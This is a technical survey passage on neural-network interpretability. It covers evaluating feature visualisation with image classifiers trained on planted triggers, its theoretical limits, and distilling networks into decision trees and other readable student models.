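
### Networks with planted associations

Researchers usually don't know what a unit or class responds to, so they can't check whether an explanation is right. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training a ResNet-50 to make twelve specific mistakes. For example, it tended to classify pictures containing a fork as "cicada" and pictures with a certain smiley sticker as "bullfrog". In other cases, the trigger was a style applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of jelly beans.

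They then tried nine methods of synthesising images that might reveal the triggers. A separate group of 100 people judged each method. For every mistake, participants saw ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No method reached 50% on average. The Fourier method showed no convincing sign of success, whether its images were made for the logit of the wrong class or for the inner units that contributed most to it. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several units, and that images for single units mostly show distracting features.

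However, another form of activation maximisation on the class logit was among the best methods. It uses a small network to draw the image and adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels. The other leading methods look for a patch that causes the mistake when pasted onto ordinary photographs. This task is closer to the question the participants had to answer, because the patch has to change how the network classifies a picture that already contains something else.

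A search for the highest "cicada" logit can produce an insect and never show a fork, because real cicadas also raise this logit. The fork is a second facet of the class. It may be a weak one, because the network made the intended mistake on only 31% of test pictures containing forks, compared with 92% or more for the stickers.

No method worked for the triggers based on style. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best overall result, though not by a statistically significant margin. The exact ranking of the methods is uncertain because the test used only twelve mistakes and a multiple-choice format. Planted associations also tend to be unusually strong, so accidental faults in real networks may be harder to find.

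This kind of test shows an advantage of synthesis that the human studies above could not measure. In those studies, the dataset examples and the new photographs came from the same collection, so the examples were bound to be relevant. If no picture in a dataset contains the smiley sticker, a synthesised image could still reveal what the sticker does, at least in principle, while examples from the dataset could not.

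### Models of brain responses

Some brain regions have well-established preferences. The fusiform face area responds more to faces than to other objects, and the parahippocampal place area responds to scenes and buildings. Researchers train networks to predict the activity of such regions from pictures or videos. If activation maximisation works on one of these networks, the image it produces for the fusiform face area should look like a face.

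Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, tried this for seven regions. For each region, they ran the search from five random starts, raising that region's predicted activity while lowering the average for the rest of the cortex. For the face area, all five starts produced images with facial features such as eyes, noses or jaws. For four regions that process vision in successive stages, the patterns became larger and more organised from one stage to the next, as neuroscientists would expect.

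The best image for the face area produced a predicted activity of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.039 for a drawing of one. The comparison used only one photograph and one drawing, but the gap suggests that the search found an image that excites the model far more than an ordinary face does. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the predicted activity was almost the same, at 0.343, but the image also had a fine, tinted texture over the face.

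The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like of the five. Bladon and Bent recommend inspecting several images and choosing a representative one by eye, and in their own display they replaced one of the face images with the clearest face the method had produced. Choosing images this way is reasonable for illustrating a region whose preference is already known, but for a unit whose preference is unknown, it would favour whatever the researcher expected to see. A user should look at all the images and treat their differences as part of the result.

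The images for the place area show how much the prior knowledge helps. All five consisted of parallel lines, mostly horizontal or diagonal, which Bladon and Bent could not recognise as scenes or buildings. Someone who did not know the region's preference would probably have called it a line detector. It is also unclear whether the search or the model failed. The known preference is the brain's, and if the model did not learn it, the search may have described the model correctly.

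In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used the activations of an image network to predict brain activity, synthesised images to activate each of five brain regions, and showed them to people in a scanner. In each of the first two people tested, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other.

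They then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Three of the five regions responded significantly more to the images made for them. The images therefore captured preferences that different people share, and the predictions held outside the model that produced them. This result is more convincing than a recognisable face, but it concerns which region an image excites. It doesn't establish that a person could work out from the image how the region responds to ordinary scenes.

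### What a maximum and a minimum can guarantee

Some of these failures could be due to poor images or inattentive readers. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also considered an ideal case, in which the search finds the exact inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and the reader knows both activations. The reader must then predict the unit's activation for any other input.

Two invented units show why this can fail. Let $x$ be the share of a dog that is visible in a picture, from 0 to 1, and let the units be

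$$f(x)=\max(0,\ 2x-1),\qquad g(x)=\min(1,\ 2x)$$

| Share of the dog visible | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of $f$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of $g$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have an activation of 0 when no dog is visible and 1 when the whole dog is visible, so the two units can have exactly the same pair of images. But when half the dog is visible, $f$ is inactive and $g$ is fully active. (Each unit has a flat stretch where other inputs do equally well. A very slight slope there would make the extremes unique and leave the problem unchanged.)

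A reader who has only the two images can always guess an activation of 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5. No other guess for the half-visible dog has a smaller maximum error. A guess of 0.7, for example, would be wrong by 0.7 if the unit is $f$.

The theorem extends this to whole classes of function. Let $D(x)$ be the reader's prediction, by any method that uses only the two extremes. For every unit in the class, there is another unit in the same class with the same extremes, here called $h$, for which the largest error is at least half the range:

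$$\max_x\ |h(x)-D(x)|\ \geq\ \frac{h_{\max}-h_{\min}}{2}$$

So the images cannot guarantee anything better than always guessing the halfway value. A related theorem shows that they cannot even guarantee a correct answer to whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The answers depend on what the reader already knows about the function:

| What the reader knows | Can the reader predict every activation closely? | Can the reader tell which extreme it is closer to? |
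|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | No | No |
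| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee, though a prediction may still be right. For convex functions, the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range instead of half. A limit on the slope helps because it restricts how a function can get from one extreme to the other. In the dog example, a slope limit of 1 would rule out both $f$ and $g$ and leave only a straight line from 0 to 1.

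Even a linear function of several inputs is not always determined by its maximum and minimum. Suppose two inputs each range from 0 to 1. The functions $x_1$ and $1-x_2$ are both 0 at $(0,1)$ and both 1 at $(1,0)$, but at $(1,1)$ the first is 1 and the second is 0. This ambiguity depends on how the search limits the input. With the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used, the input that maximises a linear function points in the same direction as its weights, and the two extreme activations are then enough to work out the rest of the function. Geirhos and colleagues also note that regularisation could help in this case. However, units in later layers are not linear functions of the pixels.

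### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem shows that misleading cases exist but not that they are common, so the method could still work well on most of the units that training produces. The theorem also measures the largest error on any possible input, including static that no camera would record. A reader who was right about every photograph but wrong about some pattern of static would count as a failure.

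Geirhos and colleagues accept that their result concerns the worst case, but reply that their counterexamples are the kind of very simple function that ordinary training could easily produce. How often training does produce such functions is unknown, and finding out would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

Participants in the human tests scored 82% because their guesses suited the particular units and photographs used, which is consistent with the theorem. Their scores fell close to chance when the photographs were slightly less extreme, which suggests that the gap between a unit's maximum and the rest of its behaviour is a practical problem too. The tests are therefore better evidence than the theorem of how useful the images are, at least for the networks they covered.

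The reasons to prefer dataset examples over synthesised images come from the experiments, not the theorem. Like synthesised images, the five or ten photographs that activate a unit most strongly leave most of its behaviour undetermined, and Geirhos and colleagues say that their results extend to this case.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception V1, using the human scores from 2023. They started searches from real photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps were easier for people to understand, with a rank correlation of $-0.36$ between the angle and the score. The straightness of the whole search path was not significantly related to the scores, so Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

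### Checking a network that somebody else trained

Someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its outputs for ordinary pictures barely change. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, should not rely on the images alone. They recommend using the images to form hypotheses about a network and other methods to confirm them.

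The simplest protection is to compare every synthesised image with the unit's dataset examples, preferably drawn from pictures the auditor has collected. If the synthesised image has nothing in common with the photographs that activate the unit most, the auditor should find out why before accepting either as a description. Agreement between them is reassuring but not conclusive, because dataset examples can also be manipulated. If a conclusion affects whether a network goes into use, the auditor should use the description to predict the network's answers and test the prediction on new pictures, as Carter and colleagues did when they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a whale.

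## Training a student model on the network's answers

A distilled student predicts the network's answer for any input, whereas a synthesised image leaves the viewer to infer how the network will respond to other inputs. Anyone who can run both models can check the student's predictions. Their quality depends heavily on which inputs the student is trained on and how much of the network's output it is trained to match.

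### The procedure

1. Choose the transfer set, the inputs on which the student will learn to imitate the teacher. Keep some real inputs out of it for testing.
2. Run the teacher on every input in the transfer set and record its outputs, which can be single answers, probabilities or logits.
3. Choose the loss, a number that measures how far the student's outputs are from the recorded ones.
4. Fit the student by adjusting it until the loss stops falling.
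5. Run both models on the test inputs and measure how often they agree.

The teacher's answers serve as the labels, so the correct answers aren't needed. The test inputs must be new to the student, because otherwise it could do well by memorising. If the transfer set includes altered copies of real inputs, the test inputs must not be among the originals. For this reason, Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020) made synthetic records only from their training records in *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*.

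### Real inputs

The usual transfer set is the teacher's own training data, which is realistic and already available but can hide the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a network answers every training example correctly but gets 20% of new inputs wrong. A student trained only on the training examples is given no examples of those mistakes, although a good explanation of the network would have to reproduce them.

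Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, compared students trained on the teacher's training data with students trained on fresh data. They trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and students on the same half, the other half or both. Students trained on the fresh half agreed with the teacher more often on test images, while those trained on the teacher's half were more accurate. Using both halves worked best, but agreement still reached only about 85%. For explanation, agreement matters more than accuracy, so fresh data is a better choice than the teacher's training data alone.

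Fresh data is often scarce, especially for tabular data such as medical or loan records. Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018) found that reusing the training data gives worse students, so they generated extra inputs with a model trained to imitate the real data.

### Why random inputs can mislead the student

The simplest synthetic inputs are random values from each input's range. Suppose nearly all of the loan network's applicants earn between 20,000 and 40,000 and owe up to 40,000, spread evenly over those ranges, but a few earn or owe as much as 100,000. Randomly generated applicants would then have incomes and debts anywhere from 0 to 100,000.

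Suppose the student is a single rule, "refuse if the debt exceeds $t$". The best threshold on the random applicants is 35,000, which makes the rule agree with the network 79% of the time. On the ordinary applicants, the same rule agrees only 62.5% of the time, while a threshold of 20,000 would agree 94% of the time. The threshold was the only number the student could adjust, and training set it to suit people with incomes of 80,000 or 90,000, who hardly ever apply.

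A more flexible student could learn both regions, but it would need enough examples of ordinary records, which are the ones that matter. If a record has 20 features and the ordinary values of each fill half its range, only about one random record in a million is ordinary in every feature. The teacher learned nothing about the other records, so its answers for them may be arbitrary.

### MUNGE

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil proposed a remedy called MUNGE in *Model Compression* (2006), where they distilled large ensembles (groups of models that make predictions jointly) into small neural networks. Artificial inputs labelled by an ensemble were not new, since Zeng and Martinez had used them in *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers* (2000). MUNGE's contribution is a simple way to keep such inputs close to the real ones. Bodensteiner (2020), in *Knowledge distillation*,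 sets out the steps:

1. For each real record, find its nearest neighbour, the most similar other record.
2. Copy the dataset without its labels.
3. Go through every value of every record in the copy. With a chosen probability, exchange the value with the neighbour's.
4. If the value is a category, exchange it exactly. If it is a number, draw each record's new value from a bell curve centred on the other record's value. The curve's standard deviation is the gap between the two values divided by a chosen number $s$.
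5. Save the altered copy and start again from the original data until there are enough records.

Suppose an applicant has an income of 50,000 and a debt of 40,000, and the nearest neighbour has an income of 46,000 and a debt of 34,000. If $s=2$ and the program exchanges the incomes but not the debts, the income gap of 4,000 gives a standard deviation of 2,000. The first applicant's new income will probably be between 44,000 and 48,000, and the neighbour's between 48,000 and 52,000. Both new records are plausible. A higher exchange probability or a smaller $s$ gives more variety but risks producing unrealistic records.

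In the 2006 experiments, students trained on MUNGE's records did better than students trained on random ones. Bodensteiner later tried a modified version of MUNGE on 19 tables, with 100,000 synthetic records for each. All 19 student networks were more accurate than networks trained directly on the data, and 17 had error rates within one percentage point of the teacher's. These results are encouraging, but they measure the students' accuracy rather than their fidelity to the teacher.

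More synthetic records help only up to a point. Fakoor and colleagues prove a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{gap on real inputs}\ \leq\ \text{gap on synthetic inputs}+\sqrt{\frac{V-\log\delta}{m}}+\lVert p-q\rVert_1$$

The gap is the average difference between student and teacher, $m$ is the number of synthetic inputs, and $V$ grows with the student's flexibility. The last term measures how much the distribution of synthetic inputs, $q$, differs from the real one, $p$. If $V-\log\delta$ is 100, increasing $m$ from 10,000 to a million shrinks the middle term from 0.1 to 0.01, but the last term stays the same.

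One method starts from real records and repeatedly replaces each value with a random draw, using an estimate of how that value depends on the others in the record. One to five rounds of this produced better students than ten, apparently because after ten rounds the records had drifted too far from the real data. Some methods for extracting decision trees instead generate new inputs as the tree grows, in the parts of the tree that need them.

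### Synthetic images

Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, found that images don't have to be realistic to be useful. They distilled one ResNet50 that sorts pictures into ten everyday classes and another that recognises breeds of pet. The students were smaller networks of the same family:

| Transfer set | Student accuracy, everyday classes | Student accuracy, pet breeds |
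|---|---|---|
| The teacher's training images | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| Other photographs of the same classes | 94.8% | 90.7% |
| Photographs of other classes | 94.7% | 85.0% |
| Abstract computer graphics | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Random noise | 69.2% | 3.4% |
| Photographs of aircraft | 11.4% | 6.5% |

The aircraft photographs are real, but training on them gave worse results on the everyday classes than training on noise, because the teacher assigned most of them to very few classes and the student received hardly any examples of the rest. When Frank and Davis altered the photographs to move them across the teacher's class boundaries, accuracy on the everyday classes rose from 11.4% to 88.1%. Nayak and Mopuri (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, had also found that unrelated images work surprisingly well if the teacher's answers to them are balanced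 across the classes.

These students are large networks, so they can learn how the teacher treats abstract graphics and still have capacity left for photographs. The one-threshold loan rule had no spare capacity, and students simple enough to read are closer to that case. The table also reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the students agree with the teacher. When Stanton and colleagues mixed noise or pictures of house numbers into a real transfer set, both accuracy and agreement fell.

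### Soft targets and temperature

The teacher's single top answer leaves out most of what its output contains. For the first loan applicant, the label "refuse" omits that the network gave refusal a probability of only 73%. With more than two classes, the label also leaves out how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a BMW, which a network is very unlikely to mistake for a rubbish truck, but much less likely to mistake for a carrot.

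Soft targets keep this information by using all the teacher's probabilities as labels. When the teacher is very confident, though, most of the probabilities are too close to zero to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits $z_i$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ this is the usual conversion, known as softmax. Higher temperatures shrink the gaps between logits and so even out the probabilities. Here is a picture of a dog in a network with three classes:

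| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Single label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft target, $T=1$ | 0.946 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Soft target, $T=5$ | 0.522 | 0.286 | 0.192 |

The label gives only the top answer, "dog", while the targets at $T=5$ also show that the network rates the picture as more like a cat than a car. The same ranking is present at $T=1$, but the probabilities for cat and car are so small that getting their order wrong adds little to the student's training loss.

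### The loss

Hinton and colleagues found that training works better if the student also learns from the true labels, where these are available. The combined loss is

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{hard}}+(1-\alpha)\,T^2L_{\text{soft}}$$

$$L_{\text{hard}}=-\log q_y(1),\qquad L_{\text{soft}}=-\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)$$

Here $p_i(T)$ and $q_i(T)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class $i$ at temperature $T$, and $y$ is the true class. $L_{\text{hard}}$ is small when the student gives the true class a high probability, and $L_{\text{soft}}$ is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The weight $\alpha$ is usually well below one half. After training, the student runs at $T=1$.

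The factor $T^2$ is there because raising the temperature weakens the gradient of $L_{\text{soft}}$ twice over. Let $v_i$ be the teacher's logits and $z_i$ the student's. The gradient with respect to $z_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{soft}}}{\partial z_i}=\frac{1}{T}(q_i-p_i)\approx\frac{z_i-v_i}{NT^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of classes. One factor of $1/T$ comes from dividing the logits by $T$. The other arises because the two sets of probabilities move closer together as $T$ rises. The approximation holds at high temperatures, with each model's logits shifted so that they average zero.

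If an untrained student gives the dog picture logits of 0, 0 and 0, the gradient for "dog" is $-0.0377$ at $T=5$ and $-0.0093$ at $T=10$, about a quarter as large. Multiplying by $T^2$ gives $-0.94$ and $-0.93$. Without this factor, doubling the temperature would cut the influence of the teacher's answers, relative to the true labels, to about a quarter of what it was.

Suppose two students give the dog picture logits of (5, 2, 0) and (5, 0, 2). Both have a loss of 0.055 on the single label, although the second has the logits for cat and car swapped. On the soft targets, the second student's loss is higher than the first's by 0.08 at $T=1$ and, after multiplying by $T^2$, by 0.94 at $T=5$.

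At very high temperatures, the method amounts to minimising the squared differences between the logits, which Caruana's group had already used as a loss. Lower temperatures give less weight to very negative logits, which may be mostly noise. In experiments on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that the best temperature depended on the student's size. All temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each of two layers, but temperatures from 2.5 to 4 were best with only 30 units per layer.

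For explanation, $\alpha$ should normally be zero, because training on the true labels moves the student away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong. Stanton and colleagues found that small values of $\alpha$ sometimes helped slightly, but larger ones mostly reduced agreement when the teacher was an ensemble.

### What soft targets add

In the digit experiments, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one trained on the true labels made 146. The same small network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at $T=20$.

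Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student still recognised most of the 3s in the test, getting 133 of 1,010 wrong. Many of these errors occurred because a constant in the student's formula was too low, which made it answer "3" too rarely. When the researchers raised that constant, the student missed only 14. They chose the adjustment using the test images, so the final figure is somewhat optimistic. Even so, the student must have learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

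Fakoor and colleagues isolated the effect of soft targets by training students on the same MUNGE inputs, labelled with either probabilities or single answers. On tables with more than two classes, average accuracy was 82.8% with probabilities and 81.0% with single answers. With two classes the difference was much smaller (83.7% against 83.6%), as one might expect when there is no ranking among the other classes to learn.

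Soft targets are less useful when the teacher is very confident. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) notes that they then begin to look like single labels. Raising the temperature can partly restore the differences between class probabilities.

### Students that fail to match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues tested how closely a student can copy its teacher. They gave each student the same architecture as its teacher, so it could match the teacher perfectly by having the same weights. They set $\alpha$ to zero so that the students were trained only to imitate their teachers.

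Distillation worked as intended with a small network that classified handwritten digits. This network, the teacher, was trained on only 200 images and was about 85% accurate. The student was trained on hundreds of thousands of images labelled by the teacher, and it gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

The same approach failed with ResNet-56, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100. Adding up to 50,000 synthetic images to the transfer set raised agreement, but it stayed below 80%. The student also became less accurate as agreement rose, because it had started out more accurate than its teacher. Larger photographs (ImageNet) and film reviews (IMDB) gave similar results:

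| Task | Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | One network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | Five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| IMDB | One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

Even these agreement figures may exaggerate how much the student learned from its particular teacher. Two independent models that are 75% and 95% accurate must agree on at least 70% of inputs, because both are usually right. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained students on a different teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

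The researchers then looked for the cause of the disagreement. Too little capacity could not explain why students with the same architecture as their teachers failed to match them, and when the teacher was an ensemble, doubling the student's depth added only 2 to 3 percentage points of agreement. A different architecture did no better. Too few or unsuitable inputs seemed a more likely cause, but the best of many ways of altering the training images raised agreement only to 86%, from 84.5% with simple flips and crops at the same temperature.

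The main problem was the training itself. Students failed to match the teacher even on the transfer set, where agreement fell to about 60% under the heaviest alterations. A smaller network, ResNet-20, reached 79% agreement on its transfer set after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. Switching to another common training algorithm gave worse results.

Stanton and colleagues next started the student's weights partway between random values and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, the trained student still matched the teacher poorly, but at 37.5% agreement rose to nearly 100%. A good solution therefore existed, but training from random weights did not reach it, much as a search for a unit's preferred input can stop at a local maximum. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to agreement.

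This explanation does not apply to every readable student. A linear student fitted by squared error has no poor local minima in which training could get stuck, so its disagreement with the teacher comes from its simplicity or its transfer set. Training can get stuck for a student with many layers, so poor agreement may be weak evidence that no simple description of the teacher exists.

### Later evidence

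Newer work also finds that a good student is not necessarily a good copy of its teacher. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compared pairs of ResNets and found that the gains in accuracy depended on the student's size, while agreement with the teacher hardly varied. Students trained to match the teacher's inner layers had probabilities closer to the teacher's than students trained on its outputs alone. This method could make better copies, but it requires access to the teacher's internals.

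*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared distilled students with the same students trained without a teacher, a control that many studies lack. The task was to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, cutting the divergence between them by more than half on average. The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes, as a student used to explain its teacher should. For compression, this is a drawback, though a small one here because distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

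A student can also copy the teacher's answers without copying the reliability of its probabilities. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, for example, about 80% of them are right. Stanton and colleagues found that the students closest to an ensemble were also the best calibrated, but *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that matching a teacher's outputs does not guarantee good calibration. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report such losses whenever they matter for the student's intended use, rather than treat retained accuracy as proof of success. An auditor who uses a student to find cases where a lender's network is unsure would need to compare both the student's decisions and its probabilities with the network's.

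## Choosing a student that people can read

A student explains a network only if people can read it, and any form simple enough to read will leave out some of what the network does. A decision tree and a set of curves, for example, leave out different things, so the choice of form partly determines what the reader learns.

### Decision trees

In a decision tree, each internal node holds a test, such as "income at most 30,000", and each outcome leads to another internal node or to a leaf, which holds an answer. Every path from the top node, called the root, to a leaf is a rule, and every input matches exactly one rule.

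Take the loan network's ordinary applicants, who earn 20,000 to 40,000 and owe up to 40,000. The network refuses them when their debt exceeds 5,000 plus half their income. Here is a tree with three tests:

- If the income is at most 30,000, refuse when the debt exceeds 17,500.
- If the income is above 30,000, refuse when the debt exceeds 22,500.

This tree matches the network on 97% of these applicants, compared with 94% for the best single debt threshold. It correctly shows that the network allows more debt at higher incomes, which the single threshold does not show. But the tree also has a sudden change at an income of 30,000 that the network lacks.

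Most programs grow trees greedily, choosing the test that best separates the answers at one node and then moving on to the nodes below. Fewer examples reach the lower nodes. If every test splits the examples in half, only about 31 of 1,000 reach each node after five tests, which may be too few for choosing the next test well. Distillation can remove this shortage because the teacher can label as many new inputs as the program needs.

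### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built an algorithm called TREPAN around this idea. It treats the network as a black box and works as follows:

1. Run the network on its training examples and use its answers as their labels.
2. Start with a tree that has only a root, and put the root in a queue.
3. Take from the queue the node where a further test could raise fidelity most.
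4. If fewer than 1,000 training examples reach this node, make up the number with new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to it, and label them with the network.
5. Find the test on a single variable that best separates the network's answers, then try to improve it by adding conditions.
6. Create a child node for each outcome. If almost all inputs that reach a child get the same answer from the network, the child stays a leaf. Otherwise it joins the queue.
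7. Stop when the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

The third step sets the order of growth. TREPAN scores each node $N$ by

$$f(N)=\text{reach}(N)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(N)\big)$$

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. A node that only 10% reach, with 55% fidelity, scores 0.045, so TREPAN expands it first. Growing the tree in this order matters when there is a size limit, because the program spends its few nodes where the tree makes the most mistakes.

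TREPAN generates an input for the fourth step by drawing each variable's value separately from the values in the training data, within the limits that the path sets. This can produce unlikely combinations, such as a very low income with a mortgage that only high earners have. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) reduces this problem by re-estimating the distributions from the training examples that reach a node, if the new distributions differ significantly from those higher up the tree. Below a test for high incomes, TREPAN would then draw debts typical of high earners. Craven considered sampling evenly from all possible inputs, but preferred the tree to match the network best where real examples are likely, since a small tree often cannot match it everywhere.

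The conditions added in the fifth step produce an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes if it meets at least $m$ of $n$ conditions. For example, a lender's tree might test whether an applicant meets at least two of three conditions: debt above 30,000, income below 25,000, and a missed payment. An ordinary tree would need five internal nodes to express this. The search adds one condition at a time, and either leaves $m$ unchanged or raises it by one. Craven's version keeps the two best candidates at each stage and rejects additions that don't significantly change how the test divides the examples.

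The sixth step needs a rule for "almost all". By Craven's formula, if about 52 inputs all get the same answer, that is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the network gives this answer to at least 95% of the inputs that reach the node.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, finding promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), finding DNA that codes for proteins, and identifying the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. They compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns from the true labels:

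| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference for promoters was not significant. They also had fewer internal nodes, especially for protein coding, where TREPAN averaged 10 and C4.5 averaged 155. For promoters, two models as accurate as this tree and network would agree on about 80% of cases even if their errors were unrelated, so the tree's fidelity shows that it captured only a little of what was particular to its network.

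Craven and Shavlik judged readability by counting nodes and conditions, without testing any readers. The two counts can differ considerably. The protein-coding tree had ten nodes but 36 conditions, and a reader has to combine several conditions at each node.

### Active sampling

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also generate new inputs for each node but return to tests on single variables. Their program first fits a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs. Each component of the mixture describes a cluster of similar records, so the program retains some of the correlation between variables. To split a node, it draws inputs from this mixture that satisfy the path's conditions, labels them with the teacher and chooses the test with the highest gain:

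$$G=H(\text{node})-H(\text{left child})-H(\text{right child}),\qquad H=\Pr(\text{reach})\Big(1-\sum_y p_y^2\Big)$$

Here $p_y$ is the share of the node's inputs for which the teacher gives answer $y$. $H$ is zero if all the answers are the same.

The loan network refuses half of its ordinary applicants, so $H$ is 0.5 at the root. A test for debts above 20,000 leaves 6% refusals on one side and 94% on the other, for a gain of 0.38. A test for incomes above 30,000 gains only 0.01, so the program would start with the debt test. With three tests, a tree that starts this way can reach only 96% fidelity, while the tree that starts with income reaches 97%. The gain measures only the immediate effect of each test, so the program can miss tests that are useful only in combination.

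*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) notes that learning decision trees is NP-hard, so no known method finds the best tree quickly in every case. It offers a faster method for networks whose activations represent the tree's paths in a suitably simple way, but this requires access to the network's internals. TREPAN and the program by Bastani and colleagues need only the network's answers.

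Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those grown by CART, a standard tree-growing program, on twelve combinations of task and teacher. Their trees had higher fidelity on all of them, but the gains were often small when the teacher was a neural network. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, fidelity rose from 0.949 to 0.956 for breast cancer and from 0.964 to 0.997 for skin diseases. Extra sampling also made the trees more repeatable. With 20,000 samples per split, two trees extracted from the same teacher had the same test at 67% of corresponding nodes, compared with 25% for an older method.

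Their most instructive example uses a random forest as the teacher, though the same method applies to networks. The forest predicted diabetes risk from medical records. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the extracted tree predicted low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently and may have received advice on preventing diabetes. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was present in both the forest and the data.

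A ranking of variables by importance would have missed this, because none of the diagnoses were among the forest's 40 most influential variables. Across all patients, abdominal pain had almost no correlation with high risk (0.008), but among those over 50 with high cholesterol the correlation was $-0.10$. Trees are good at exposing effects that exist only in a subgroup, because each test applies only to the inputs that have passed the tests above it.

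### Soft decision trees

Trees with tests on single variables suit tables of records but not images, where a single pixel means very little. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, use the whole input at every node. Node $i$ has a weight for each input number, and sends the input to the right with probability

$$p_i(x)=\sigma\big(\beta(x\cdot w_i+b_i)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

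where $w_i$ is the list of weights, called a filter, $b_i$ is a constant, and $\beta$ controls how decisive the node is. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path.

One such node can reproduce the loan network's rule for ordinary applicants. With income and debt measured in tens of thousands of dollars, the weights are $-0.5$ for income and 1 for debt, and the constant is $-0.5$. For an applicant whose income and debt are both 20,000 dollars, the sum is $2-1-0.5=0.5$. The probability of going right, towards refusal, is 0.62 if $\beta=1$ and 0.92 if $\beta=5$. This probability exceeds one half exactly when the debt is more than 5,000 dollars plus half the income.

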